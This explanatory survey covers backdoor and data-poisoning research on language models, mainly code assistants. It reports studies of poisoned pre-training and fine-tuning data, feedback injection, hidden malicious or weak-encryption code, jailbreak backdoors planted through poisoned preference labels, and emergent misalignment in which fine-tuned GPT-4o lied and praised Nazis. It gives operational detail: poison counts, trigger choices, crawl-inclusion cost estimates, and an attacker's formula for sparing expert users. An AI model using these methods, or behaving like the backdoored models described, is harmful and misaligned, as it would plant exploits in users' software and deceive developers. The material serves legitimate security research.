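Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more data, so this would make them harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, regardless of model size.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each had about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

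The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output (a measure of how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference.

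The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was

- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, or about one token in 29,000;
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, or about one token in 619,000.

At the older assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

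The second payload was a switch from English to German, which requires the model to keep producing sensible text. To test it, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates.

The exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into a single batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. The researchers suspect that the number of successive updates containing poison matters as well as the number of examples. This might explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more here than their share of the data, whereas Halder and colleagues' formula includes the share. Their formula describes weights that have settled at the best compromise for the whole mixture.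 But in pre-training, the model may see each document only once, and it can retain something from each poisoned update even if it then trains on a great deal of clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a payload more relevant to output restrictions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open chat model, to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and none that lacked it. It also refused 93% of harmful requests with a similar but incorrect trigger.

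The poisoned model's score on an easy science quiz fell from 95% to 75%. A developer could not have attributed this drop to an attack, because the score of a model fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data fell to 50%.

The researchers repeated the harmful-compliance attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and needed more poisoned examples. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. This took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed was therefore nearly constant as the dataset grew, but it depended on other training settings. Changing the size of the weight updates, for example, moved the number from 20 to 90.

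### How far the result extends

The researchers did not show that the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document result survives the training that turns a raw model into a product, which is the result's main weakness. In their other experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also imitated safety training by giving poisoned models examples of German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same method reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

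Their payloads were also simple. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, Anthropic considers it unclear whether the method could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than current leading models, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

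No one appears to have published an exact replication of the study, but several newer experiments address its gaps. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, poisoned only the pre-training data and then put the models through clean instruction, safety and reinforcement training. The backdoor survived in models of up to 4 billion parameters and was stronger in the larger ones, though the main results for these agents needed a poison rate of 0.1%.

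Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload. Others stated that rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change, and the backdoors they produced usually survived the clean training much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that such training changes how a model responds without correcting what it has learned. Prose is also harder for a developer to filter out, because it lacks the markers of a copied conversation.

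Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite effect of size, with larger models generally keeping a smaller share of the poisoning's effect after clean fine-tuning. They poisoned models with short texts that favoured one company over a competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1% poison rate raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after clean fine-tuning.

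Graf and colleagues planted a general bias with no rare trigger, so the two experiments are not direct opposites. Clean fine-tuning may cover ordinary questions about companies, or similar ones, but is unlikely to include examples with a rare trigger that would correct a backdoor. Still, the results show that poison in the pre-training data does not always reach the finished model.

The number of examples needed in fine-tuning also varies more than one might expect from the figure of 250. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples were enough for at least 99% success in two attack scenarios, while three other scenarios on the same task stayed below 8% even at twice the poison rate. An attacker therefore can't assume that a number that works for one payload will work for another.

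### Getting poison into public training data

To poison pre-training data, the attacker needs to control only some of the text the developer will collect. He doesn't choose the model, the filters or the later training, and may never learn whether the developer included his documents.

For code, an attacker can publish a repository, a project folder that others can copy. Some datasets only include repositories with enough GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Rubel and colleagues cite a price of about $2 per star and a threshold of 600 stars, so passing this check would cost about $1,200. Other code datasets, including the Stack, require no stars.

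Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a poisoned comment on an ordinary web page would reach a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 (the page has a comment section) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset must try commenting on about 190,000 pages. Allowing for less favourable conditions, the researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages. They consider this feasible with automated commenting. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, and they tested only one set of filters, from the open dataset Dolma 3. Filters designed for source code could give a very different result.

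In the calculation, curation helped mostly by discarding pages in bulk. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages, so the filters were not detecting the attack. Rewriting the documents with a language model was more selective: it removed gibberish payloads like those of Souly and colleagues, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived.

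Provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, could help a developer treat risky sources differently. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to find sudden additions. They did not test any of these measures.

### Poisoning fine-tuning data

Developers often keep their fine-tuning sets private. To poison one, an attacker must get examples into it, perhaps by working for a contractor that writes them or by contributing to a public collection. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practical difficulty of doing this less than the difficulty of poisoning web data.

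If developers record who supplied each training example, they can remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. But someone must first notice a problem, and the poisoned examples may look normal. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) describes ProAttack, which poisons text classifiers with correctly labelled examples and uses an ordinary prompt as the trigger. In some tests, it needed only six poisoned examples.

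The same researchers found that fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation substantially reduced the success of ProAttack and two other attacks. This method trains a small set of additional weights instead of changing the whole model, which apparently left the model less room to store the association. The protection weakened as the number of trainable weights increased. These tests used classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, so they are only indirect evidence about models that write code.

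### Poisoning through user feedback

Some coding assistants collect user feedback to improve the product. An attacker needs only an account to exploit this. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) calls the method feedback data injection.

The attacker submits requests that contain the trigger, then edits the assistant's suggestions to include the payload. If the company trains on corrected suggestions, each edit becomes a poisoned example. A script can repeat this through many accounts. Unlike someone who publishes a repository and waits, this attacker chooses a specific product and can try again after each update.

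Sun and colleagues suggest that the attacker measure his progress by sending the updated system N triggered requests. If the payload never appears, he treats the attack as a failure, because its success rate is presumably below 1/N. This rule is rough, because even if none of 100 requests produces the payload, the true rate could still be about 3% at the 95% confidence level.

The researchers identified seven parts of a coding assistant that can learn from feedback, including the filters before and after the model, the program that ranks suggestions and the one that repairs errors. Poisoned feedback could therefore weaken both the model and the filter meant to check its output.

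The researchers demonstrated the attack on two systems they built from published designs. One searched past feedback for examples to add to new prompts, so the attack worked by prompt injection and left the weights unchanged. The other, based on the open-source assistant Fauxpilot, was trained further on feedback, and a small number of crafted examples gave it a backdoor. Neither was a commercial product, so the results do not show that the attack works on products such as Copilot.

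Some systems reject feedback that contains syntax errors or changes a suggestion too much. Sun and colleagues proposed discovering these rules by submitting several groups of harmless samples and observing which ones affect the system. They also found existing defences against the attack ineffective.

### Publishing a poisoned model

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls the entire training process. He can also publish an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes how an existing model behaves. He still has to persuade people to download the model or adapter.

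*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison much or even all of the training data, because nobody else inspects it. Defences that work at poison rates of 5% or less may therefore fail against this attacker.

Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an open model with ten poisoned examples until it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on another person's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

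A company that downloads a backdoored model may assume that fine-tuning it on its own clean data makes it safe. In the MetaBackdoor tests, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

A digital signature prevents an attacker from replacing a well-known model with a poisoned copy, provided that users check the signature and know which publisher to expect. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can then check the signature, and the check fails if even one weight has changed since the signing.

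The signature does not show what happened during training. If the clinic's supplier unknowingly trained on poisoned code and then signed the model, the signature would be valid, but the upload function would still lack its file check. The clinic would also need to know where the training data came from, both for the supplier's model and for any base model or adapter it was built on.

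## Forbidden code inserted into an ordinary programmer's work

A backdoor can target a programmer who asks only for ordinary code. The trigger makes the model add something that the model's developer forbids. Researchers have demonstrated this with weak security settings, and later with code that attacks the user's machine.

### From an innocent request to an accepted suggestion

Suppose the programmer at the clinic asks for her upload function again. The trigger is still the clinic's name in the file header, but this time the poisoned model has learned to add a few lines that send each patient's file to an outside server.

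The model receives the programmer's open file along with her request, so she supplies the trigger without doing anything unusual. A prompt check finds nothing wrong with the request.

Refusal training would normally be the next defense, but the programmer's request gives the model no reason to refuse. OpenAI scores malware refusals with expert-written cases that test how a model responds when malware comes up. A model with a perfect score on them should still write an upload function for a clinic. Refusal training might help if it also taught the model never to add malicious code unasked, but the poisoned examples train the same weights to add it when the clinic's name is present.

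The added lines then appear in the answer. An output filter is the first safeguard that can examine the lines themselves. If the filter misses them, the programmer sees a function that does what she asked. She tests it with a sample file, the file arrives, and she accepts the suggestion.

Once the programmer accepts the payload, it is part of the clinic's software and no longer depends on the model. It can even spread without the trigger. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) observed in *You Autocomplete Me* that a completion model generally repeats a choice the programmer has already made in the same file. If she accepts a weak setting once, a clean model installed later may suggest it again in that file.

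### A weak encryption setting in one project's files

Schuster and colleagues attacked two kinds of completion model. One was Pythia, a design Microsoft had used in its IntelliCode tool. It is unrelated to the larger open model of the same name in the previous section. The other was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. The researchers trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories.

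The researchers' main payload was ECB, a poor choice of encryption mode. Encryption software divides data into blocks, and the mode determines how it processes them. ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption, and an eavesdropper can see where the data repeats. Encryption libraries still offer ECB, and programmers still choose it by mistake. The researchers also tested an outdated protocol for secure connections and a weak way of turning passwords into encryption keys.

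This attacker cannot change what the programmer types, so he relies on a trigger that she will type anyway. In the untargeted attack, the trigger is any point in a program where she has to choose an encryption mode. The targeted attack also requires the file to contain something typical of one project or company, such as a copyright line or the name of an internal module. For most of the repositories in the test set, one to three such features could identify the great majority of files.

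To train the targeted backdoor, the researchers made versions of the same files with and without the identifying feature. The versions with the feature used ECB, and the others used a safer encryption mode.

They tried the attack on three real projects, using the GPT-2 model. In one, a music downloader called NetEase, the clean model gave the safer mode, CBC, a probability of 92.9% and ECB 3.8%. After the attack, ECB's probability rounded to 100%. In files from other projects, the model's average confidence in ECB fell from 5.6% to 0.0%, probably because of the contrasting examples. Someone who tested the poisoned model on those files would have found it slightly safer than before.

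There were only four outside files for each setting, so that result is weak on its own, but a larger test showed a similar pattern. In one targeted attack, the chance that the model suggested ECB first rose from 0% to 73% in the chosen repository, while it almost never did so elsewhere. The untargeted attack raised that chance to 100% everywhere. In the three case studies, the model's accuracy on ordinary completions fell from 92.6% to between 91.1% and 91.6%.

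These figures are for an attacker who fine-tunes the finished model himself. The researchers also showed that someone with less access could influence suggestions by adding files to the repositories used for training. They found existing defences largely ineffective.

In a simplification that favoured the attack, the researchers took the identifying features from the same files they used to test the model. A real attacker would have only older files and would need new ones to share those features. That seems reasonable to expect of a copyright line or a module that nearly every file imports, but less so in a project that changes quickly.

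### Malicious code inside working programs

In their system, MalInstructCoder, Hossen and colleagues replaced the weak setting with code that does harm by itself. They assume the attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning examples, perhaps as an outside contractor. The attacker can alter a small number of answers but has no access to the model or the training process.

The researchers used one language model to generate more than 14,000 payloads of up to five lines, such as code that steals data or gives a stranger remote access. They used a second model to insert these payloads into correct answers to programming requests, then fine-tuned three open code models on 16,393 Python examples.

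In the backdoor attack, they poisoned only 81 of the examples, or about 0.5%. The trigger was an innocent-looking sentence about code style. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems:

| Model | Malicious answers with trigger | Malicious answers without trigger | Problems solved by clean model | Problems solved by backdoored model, no trigger | Problems solved by backdoored model, with trigger |
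|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.3% | 0.8% | 41.5% | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 81.7% | 0.7% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 76.9% | 0.5% | 44.1% | 45.2% | 40.3% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored models solved about as many problems as the clean ones.

The last column is harder to interpret because the researchers disabled each payload before running the program. The scores therefore show that the rest of the program worked, but not that it would have worked with the payload active. The researchers could find the payloads because the poisoned examples had taught the models to mark each one with a pair of tags, which a real attacker would leave out.

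Larger versions of the models, up to 34 billion parameters, were also vulnerable, and the attack's success rate did not consistently rise or fall with size. The rate varied more, from 38% to 95%, when the researchers disguised the payloads or made them activate only under a certain condition.

In a second attack, the trigger was any request about managing an operating system, such as finding the total size of the files in a folder. With 162 poisoned examples, the three models produced malicious code in 75.5% to 86.7% of answers to such requests. An administrator could set off this backdoor many times a day without using any special phrase.

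The researchers also spread the same number of poisoned answers over random requests. The resulting models wrote malicious code in at most 1% of their answers, roughly the share of poisoned examples in training. Because no feature marked the poisoned requests, the models could not learn when to produce the payload. The trigger makes a small number of examples effective by concentrating them on one kind of input.

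GPT-3.5 judged which answers were malicious, partly by whether the code ran arbitrary system commands. Legitimate administration scripts often do this, so GPT-3.5 may have flagged some harmless answers. Another experiment suggests there were few of these false alarms. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to remove training examples whose answers did not match their requests, then fine-tuned the models on the rest. The rate of malicious answers to operating-system requests dropped to between 2.4% and 4.6%, so false alarms probably account for no more than that.

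The same experiment shows that cleaning the training data can stop this attack, even when the attacker has poisoned 5% or 10% of it. But these payloads had nothing to do with the requests, which made them easy to pick out. Hossen and colleagues warn that an attacker could write payloads that seem relevant.

Their results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a model trained to refuse, such as a recent commercial model with a detailed malware policy, because the models they tested rarely refused. When the researchers openly asked the clean versions to include a malicious snippet, the models did so in 57% to 81% of answers. GPT-3.5 did so in 98%.

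### Sparing the users who would notice

A payload that appears in everyone's code will eventually reach someone who recognises it. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, propose a backdoor that attacks only users who lack the skill to check the code. They describe the attacker as trying to maximise the average value of

A(s) × (κ − D(s, C)) × T(κ).

A(s) is the harm a piece of code s can do, on a scale from 0 to 1. D(s, C) is the probability that a user with skill C notices it. The attacker chooses κ, the risk of exposure he will accept. T(κ) is how long the malicious model stays in use, which is longer when κ is lower.

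For example, suppose a payload has a harm score of 0.9 and the attacker accepts a risk of 0.2. If a beginner has a 5% chance of noticing the payload, the first two terms multiply to 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.135. If an expert has a 70% chance, they multiply to 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.45. The attacker gains by attacking the beginner and loses by attacking the expert, so the model should give the expert clean code.

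Since the attacker cannot see who is using the model, the model would have to estimate each user's skill from the request. The experiments tested a simpler trigger, a sentence stating that the user could not write code. Wu and Sang also trained models on up to ten paraphrases of this sentence and tested them on five new ones. The attack worked better with more paraphrases in training. Wu and Sang did not test whether a model could recognise a beginner from the wording of an ordinary question. Other experiments have used different facts about the setting as triggers, such as the current year in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

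Wu and Sang fine-tuned five open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. When they poisoned 5% of the training examples, a short payload appeared in 75% to 100% of triggered answers from four of the models, and in 27% from the smallest. A payload of more than 700 characters succeeded less often in most models, which suggests that an attacker may have to choose between greater harm and greater reliability. At a poison rate of 20%, most models produced the payload every time.

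None of the models produced the payload without the trigger. However, each test used only the 164 HumanEval problems, so the true rate could still be almost 2%.

These poison rates are much higher than the 0.5% that Hossen and colleagues used on similar models. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because Wu and Sang counted only their own chosen payload, while Hossen and colleagues counted anything the judge classified as malicious.

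A single model can also hold several of these backdoors. Wu and Sang trained three models on up to five triggers, each with its own payload, and the average success rate was above 99% in every case. An attacker could therefore prepare a subtle weakness for users with some experience and a more damaging payload for beginners.

They also tried a payload that searches the user's computer for training datasets and poisons them, so that the next model trained there would be worse. With about 50 poisoned examples, or 0.3% of the training data, the payload appeared in 4.3% of triggered answers from one model and never in those from the other four. Even at this low rate, a user who sent that one model 1,000 triggered requests would receive the payload about 43 times, and running it once would be enough to poison the datasets it finds.

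All the success rates in these three studies come from models released before 2025. The open models that Hossen and colleagues and Wu and Sang used date from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-2 is older. The newer experiments by Katie Paxton-Fear and by Hu and colleagues, described in the previous section, support the general method, but they did not repeat these attacks or measure how often such a payload would get past a commercial product's filters.

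### Why insecure code is harder to forbid than malicious code

Insecure code contains a weakness that someone could exploit later, while malicious code does the harm itself when it runs. The clinic's function is insecure if it encrypts patient files with ECB, and malicious if it sends copies of the files to a stranger.

A developer can often recognise malicious code by comparing it with the request. A function for saving uploads has no obvious reason to contact an unknown server or change the computer's firewall. Hossen and colleagues' data filter was effective because it made this comparison. The comparison can fail when the request itself involves networks or system commands, which may be why an attacker would choose operating-system tasks as a trigger.

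Insecure code usually does what the programmer asked for. She asked for encryption, and ECB is a form of encryption. The developer could ban ECB by name, but that would also stop the model from helping a programmer read old files encrypted with it. A list of banned settings also covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of.

Some settings are a matter of degree. One payload used by Schuster and colleagues was a low iteration count, the number of times a calculation is repeated to turn a password into an encryption key. More iterations slow down an intruder's guesses at the password. The researchers took 1,000 as the recommended minimum, but any fixed number becomes outdated as computers get faster. The right number also depends on what the password protects, and the model may not have that information.

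Insecure code is also common without any attack. Two of the three projects in Schuster and colleagues' case studies already misused encryption. A developer who finds a weak setting in a model's output therefore has little reason to suspect a backdoor. The developer would have much more reason to investigate if the model added code that opens remote access to the user's machine.

An insecure payload is easier for the attacker to deny but requires more work afterwards, because he has to find where the clinic is running the weak code and then exploit it. A malicious payload can act at once, but a single careful reader may expose the whole attack. Researchers have also produced payloads that conventional scanners miss.

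### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A feature of the prompt can also make a model's code less secure when nobody is known to have planted a trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report from the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes such a case in DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this open model, which has 671 billion parameters, in January 2025.

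CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 different system prompts. Some prompts described the customer, for instance as a bank or a health care provider, and some added a political or geographical detail. None of this information was relevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests, and used the raw model so that no outside filter could affect the answers.

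With no added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the system prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Each system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give.

CrowdStrike found statistically significant changes for several details, including mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It does not name the statistical test or say whether it corrected for testing 121 system prompts. With that many prompts, a few would probably look unusual by chance. But those chance results would not cluster around politically sensitive subjects, so the pattern is better evidence than any single figure.

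A language model scored the security of the code, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sample answers. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a difference between prompts rather than create one. But the result could be misleading if the model scored code more harshly when the code contained a sensitive name, and 85 answers are too few to rule this out for each name.

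CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked and had user accounts, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% of them stored passwords with insecure protection or none. The flaws in sites for a football fan club were less serious.

The refusals are the clearest sign that training linked some of these names to different behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1's written reasoning often included a detailed plan for the answer before the refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the raw model, the refusals must have come from the weights.

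CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that political training taught the model negative associations with certain names, which may then have affected its code. Chinese law encourages such training by requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When the effects of narrow training spread to unrelated tasks in this way, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

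A simpler possibility is that irrelevant details can disrupt a model's coding for reasons unrelated to politics. In Wu and Sang's control tests, before any poisoning, adding the sentence about being unable to write code reduced the share of problems that DeepSeek-Coder solved from 57.3% to 4.3% and the share that CodeLlama solved from 37.2% to 4.9%. Wu and Sang later used the sentence as a trigger.

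This explanation would not easily account for the concentration on politically sensitive names, but a comparison with other models would be a better test. CrowdStrike reports baseline rates for two Western models, but not how much the same political details changed the security of their code.

The measurements also look unlike those of a deliberate backdoor. In the main backdoor test of Hossen and colleagues, where the payloads were neither disguised nor dormant, the three models produced malicious code in about 77% to 86% of answers when triggered and in fewer than 1% otherwise. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in about a quarter of its answers to the Tibet prompt and about a fifth without it, an increase that would be of little use to an attacker. The small effect does not rule out intent, however, since a saboteur might accept a small increase because it is so hard to prove.

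The cause makes little difference to a programmer who receives the weaker code. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they plan to use it, because general benchmarks are unlikely to contain the details that affect its behaviour there. A clinic in Tibet, for example, would need to include its name and location in the test prompts and compare the results with those for a clinic elsewhere.

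CrowdStrike's report includes no reply from DeepSeek. Testing copies of the model from before and after each training stage could show which stage produced the effect, but outsiders would need DeepSeek's cooperation to do this.

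## Refusals lifted for anyone who knows the trigger

A backdoor can also let a user get forbidden code by openly asking for it. The model refuses requests for malware unless they include the trigger. Researchers call this a jailbreak backdoor.

Unlike the programmer at the clinic, this user knows the trigger, and the victims are the people he attacks with the code. A jailbreak backdoor has to defeat refusal training, which the clinic's backdoor did not. Prompt checks and output filters are also more likely to catch a jailbreak backdoor, because both the request and the answer plainly involve malware.

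*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests both kinds of backdoor, along with one that targets the system prompt. If a company uses that prompt to restrict its model to a single field, such as health care, the trigger makes the model answer requests about anything else. A similar trigger could make a bank's customer assistant write code.

### Poisoning the preferences behind a refusal

An attacker can make refusal training conditional by rewarding refusals when the trigger is absent and compliance when it is present. Souly and colleagues did this with written examples of both. An earlier attack, by Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used only human judgements of the model's answers. It targeted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

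1. People called annotators write prompts, including harmful ones. The model gives two answers to each, and the annotator marks the less harmful one as better.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to reproduce the annotators' choices.
3. The developer trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The attacker is one of the annotators. He writes harmful prompts, adds the trigger, and marks the more harmful answer as better. He can't change the weights or write the model's answers himself. If r(p, a) is the reward for answer a to prompt p, he wants the reward model to learn that

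- r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful);
- r(p + trigger, harmful) > r(p + trigger, harmless).

In step 3, the chat model receives a higher reward for harmful answers whenever the trigger is present. A developer can't find the poisoned examples just by searching for harmful text, because this kind of dataset needs harmful prompts and answers to teach the model what to avoid.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by adding a trigger and swapping the labels in part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They used the altered dataset to train Meta's open Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

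The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, this share fell to 42.5% with the trigger but was 74.5% without it. When they poisoned 5% of the data, the share with the trigger was 28.2%.

The chat model was harder to corrupt and generally acquired the backdoor only at a poison rate of 5%, or about 2,100 conversations. A rate of 3% was enough if the researchers ran step 3 twice over the data or poisoned only conversations about murder. The murder backdoor, however, worked poorly on other topics. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates some wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree. They think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

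The chat model sees more poisoned prompts in two passes over data that is 3% poisoned than in one pass at 5%, but the two passes produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters more in pre-training and in fine-tuning on written examples. The different training method may explain the conflict, but Rando and Tramèr's conclusion rests on one comparison, and unlike Souly and colleagues, they did not vary the size of the clean dataset.

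The attack also depends on how the developer organises the work. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts in step 3 and does not check the labels. They also assume that the same person writes a prompt and ranks its answers, as happened when Anthropic collected the data. If the developer gave those jobs to different people, it would be harder for an attacker to attach the wrong label to his own trigger.

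Rando and Tramèr used general harmful prompts and measured success by the harmfulness scores a clean reward model gave the answers. Many of their published sample answers are only a few words agreeing with a violent or criminal suggestion. Such answers are harmful, but a user who wants malware needs a complete program.

### Stronger attacks, with little testing on code

In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) later tested the model that Rando and Tramèr released and found its backdoor fairly weak, with an attack success rate of 26.9% on 208 harmful instructions.

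Zhang and colleagues also built their own backdoor by fine-tuning models whose weights they controlled. They report its average success rate as 93.9% in one place and 96.5% in another. On three larger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, it succeeded 87.0% to 93.3% of the time. In the three models they studied most closely, the false-trigger rate was at most 1.4%, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by about one percentage point or less.

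Another recent attack targets reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to train models in mathematics and programming. In this method, a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on the code. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak backdoor by adding a small amount of poisoned training data, without changing the checking program. The trigger lowered the model's safety performance by an average of 73% across several jailbreak benchmarks.

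| Backdoored model | What the attacker controls | Requests tested | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr's released model, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Preference labels | 208 general harmful instructions | 26.9% success |
| Souly and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning examples | General harmful questions | 96% compliance |
| Guo and colleagues' models | Part of the reinforcement learning data | Jailbreak benchmarks | Safety performance 73% lower on average |
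| Zhang and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B | Weights | 208 general harmful instructions | 98.6% success |
| A public Sleeper Agents model, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Weights | 88 instructions about code and cybersecurity | 93.2% success |

Only the last row of the table isolates coding requests. The model in that row is a version of Mistral 7B, an older open model, with a backdoor of the kind Anthropic described in *Sleeper Agents*. The general set probably contains some coding requests too, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them separately.

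A success rate of 93.2% suggests that a trigger can get a model to answer harmful coding requests about as reliably as other harmful requests, but the figure comes from one small model. Zhang and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the model answers instead of refusing, so the rate doesn't measure how many of the programs would work.

Some code models, including the open models that Hossen and colleagues tested, refuse few requests even without a backdoor. A jailbreak backdoor would be more useful to an attacker in a model with a strict malware policy, but none of these experiments appears to have tested such a model.

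### Insecure code that changed answers about other subjects

Training on bad code can also affect answers that have nothing to do with code. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered and named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. Their training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with vulnerable code, according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The users had not asked for vulnerable code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

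After fine-tuning on this set, GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of open-ended questions, and to 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble a coding task. Both figures come from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study.

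The 20% rate probably overstates how often this happens, because it comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone did not seem to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions.

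In the backdoored variant, the training examples contained insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, even to questions unrelated to programming.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a similar dependence can arise without anyone planning it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the system prompt told it to format its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%.

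The legitimate-purpose control had a similar weakness in a newer model, GPT-4.1. It behaved normally on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

### Competing explanations and failed replications

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute emergent misalignment to the characters a model learns to imitate in pre-training. They compared GPT-4o's internal states before and after fine-tuning on bad answers and found that several patterns, which they call persona features, became more active. One was associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

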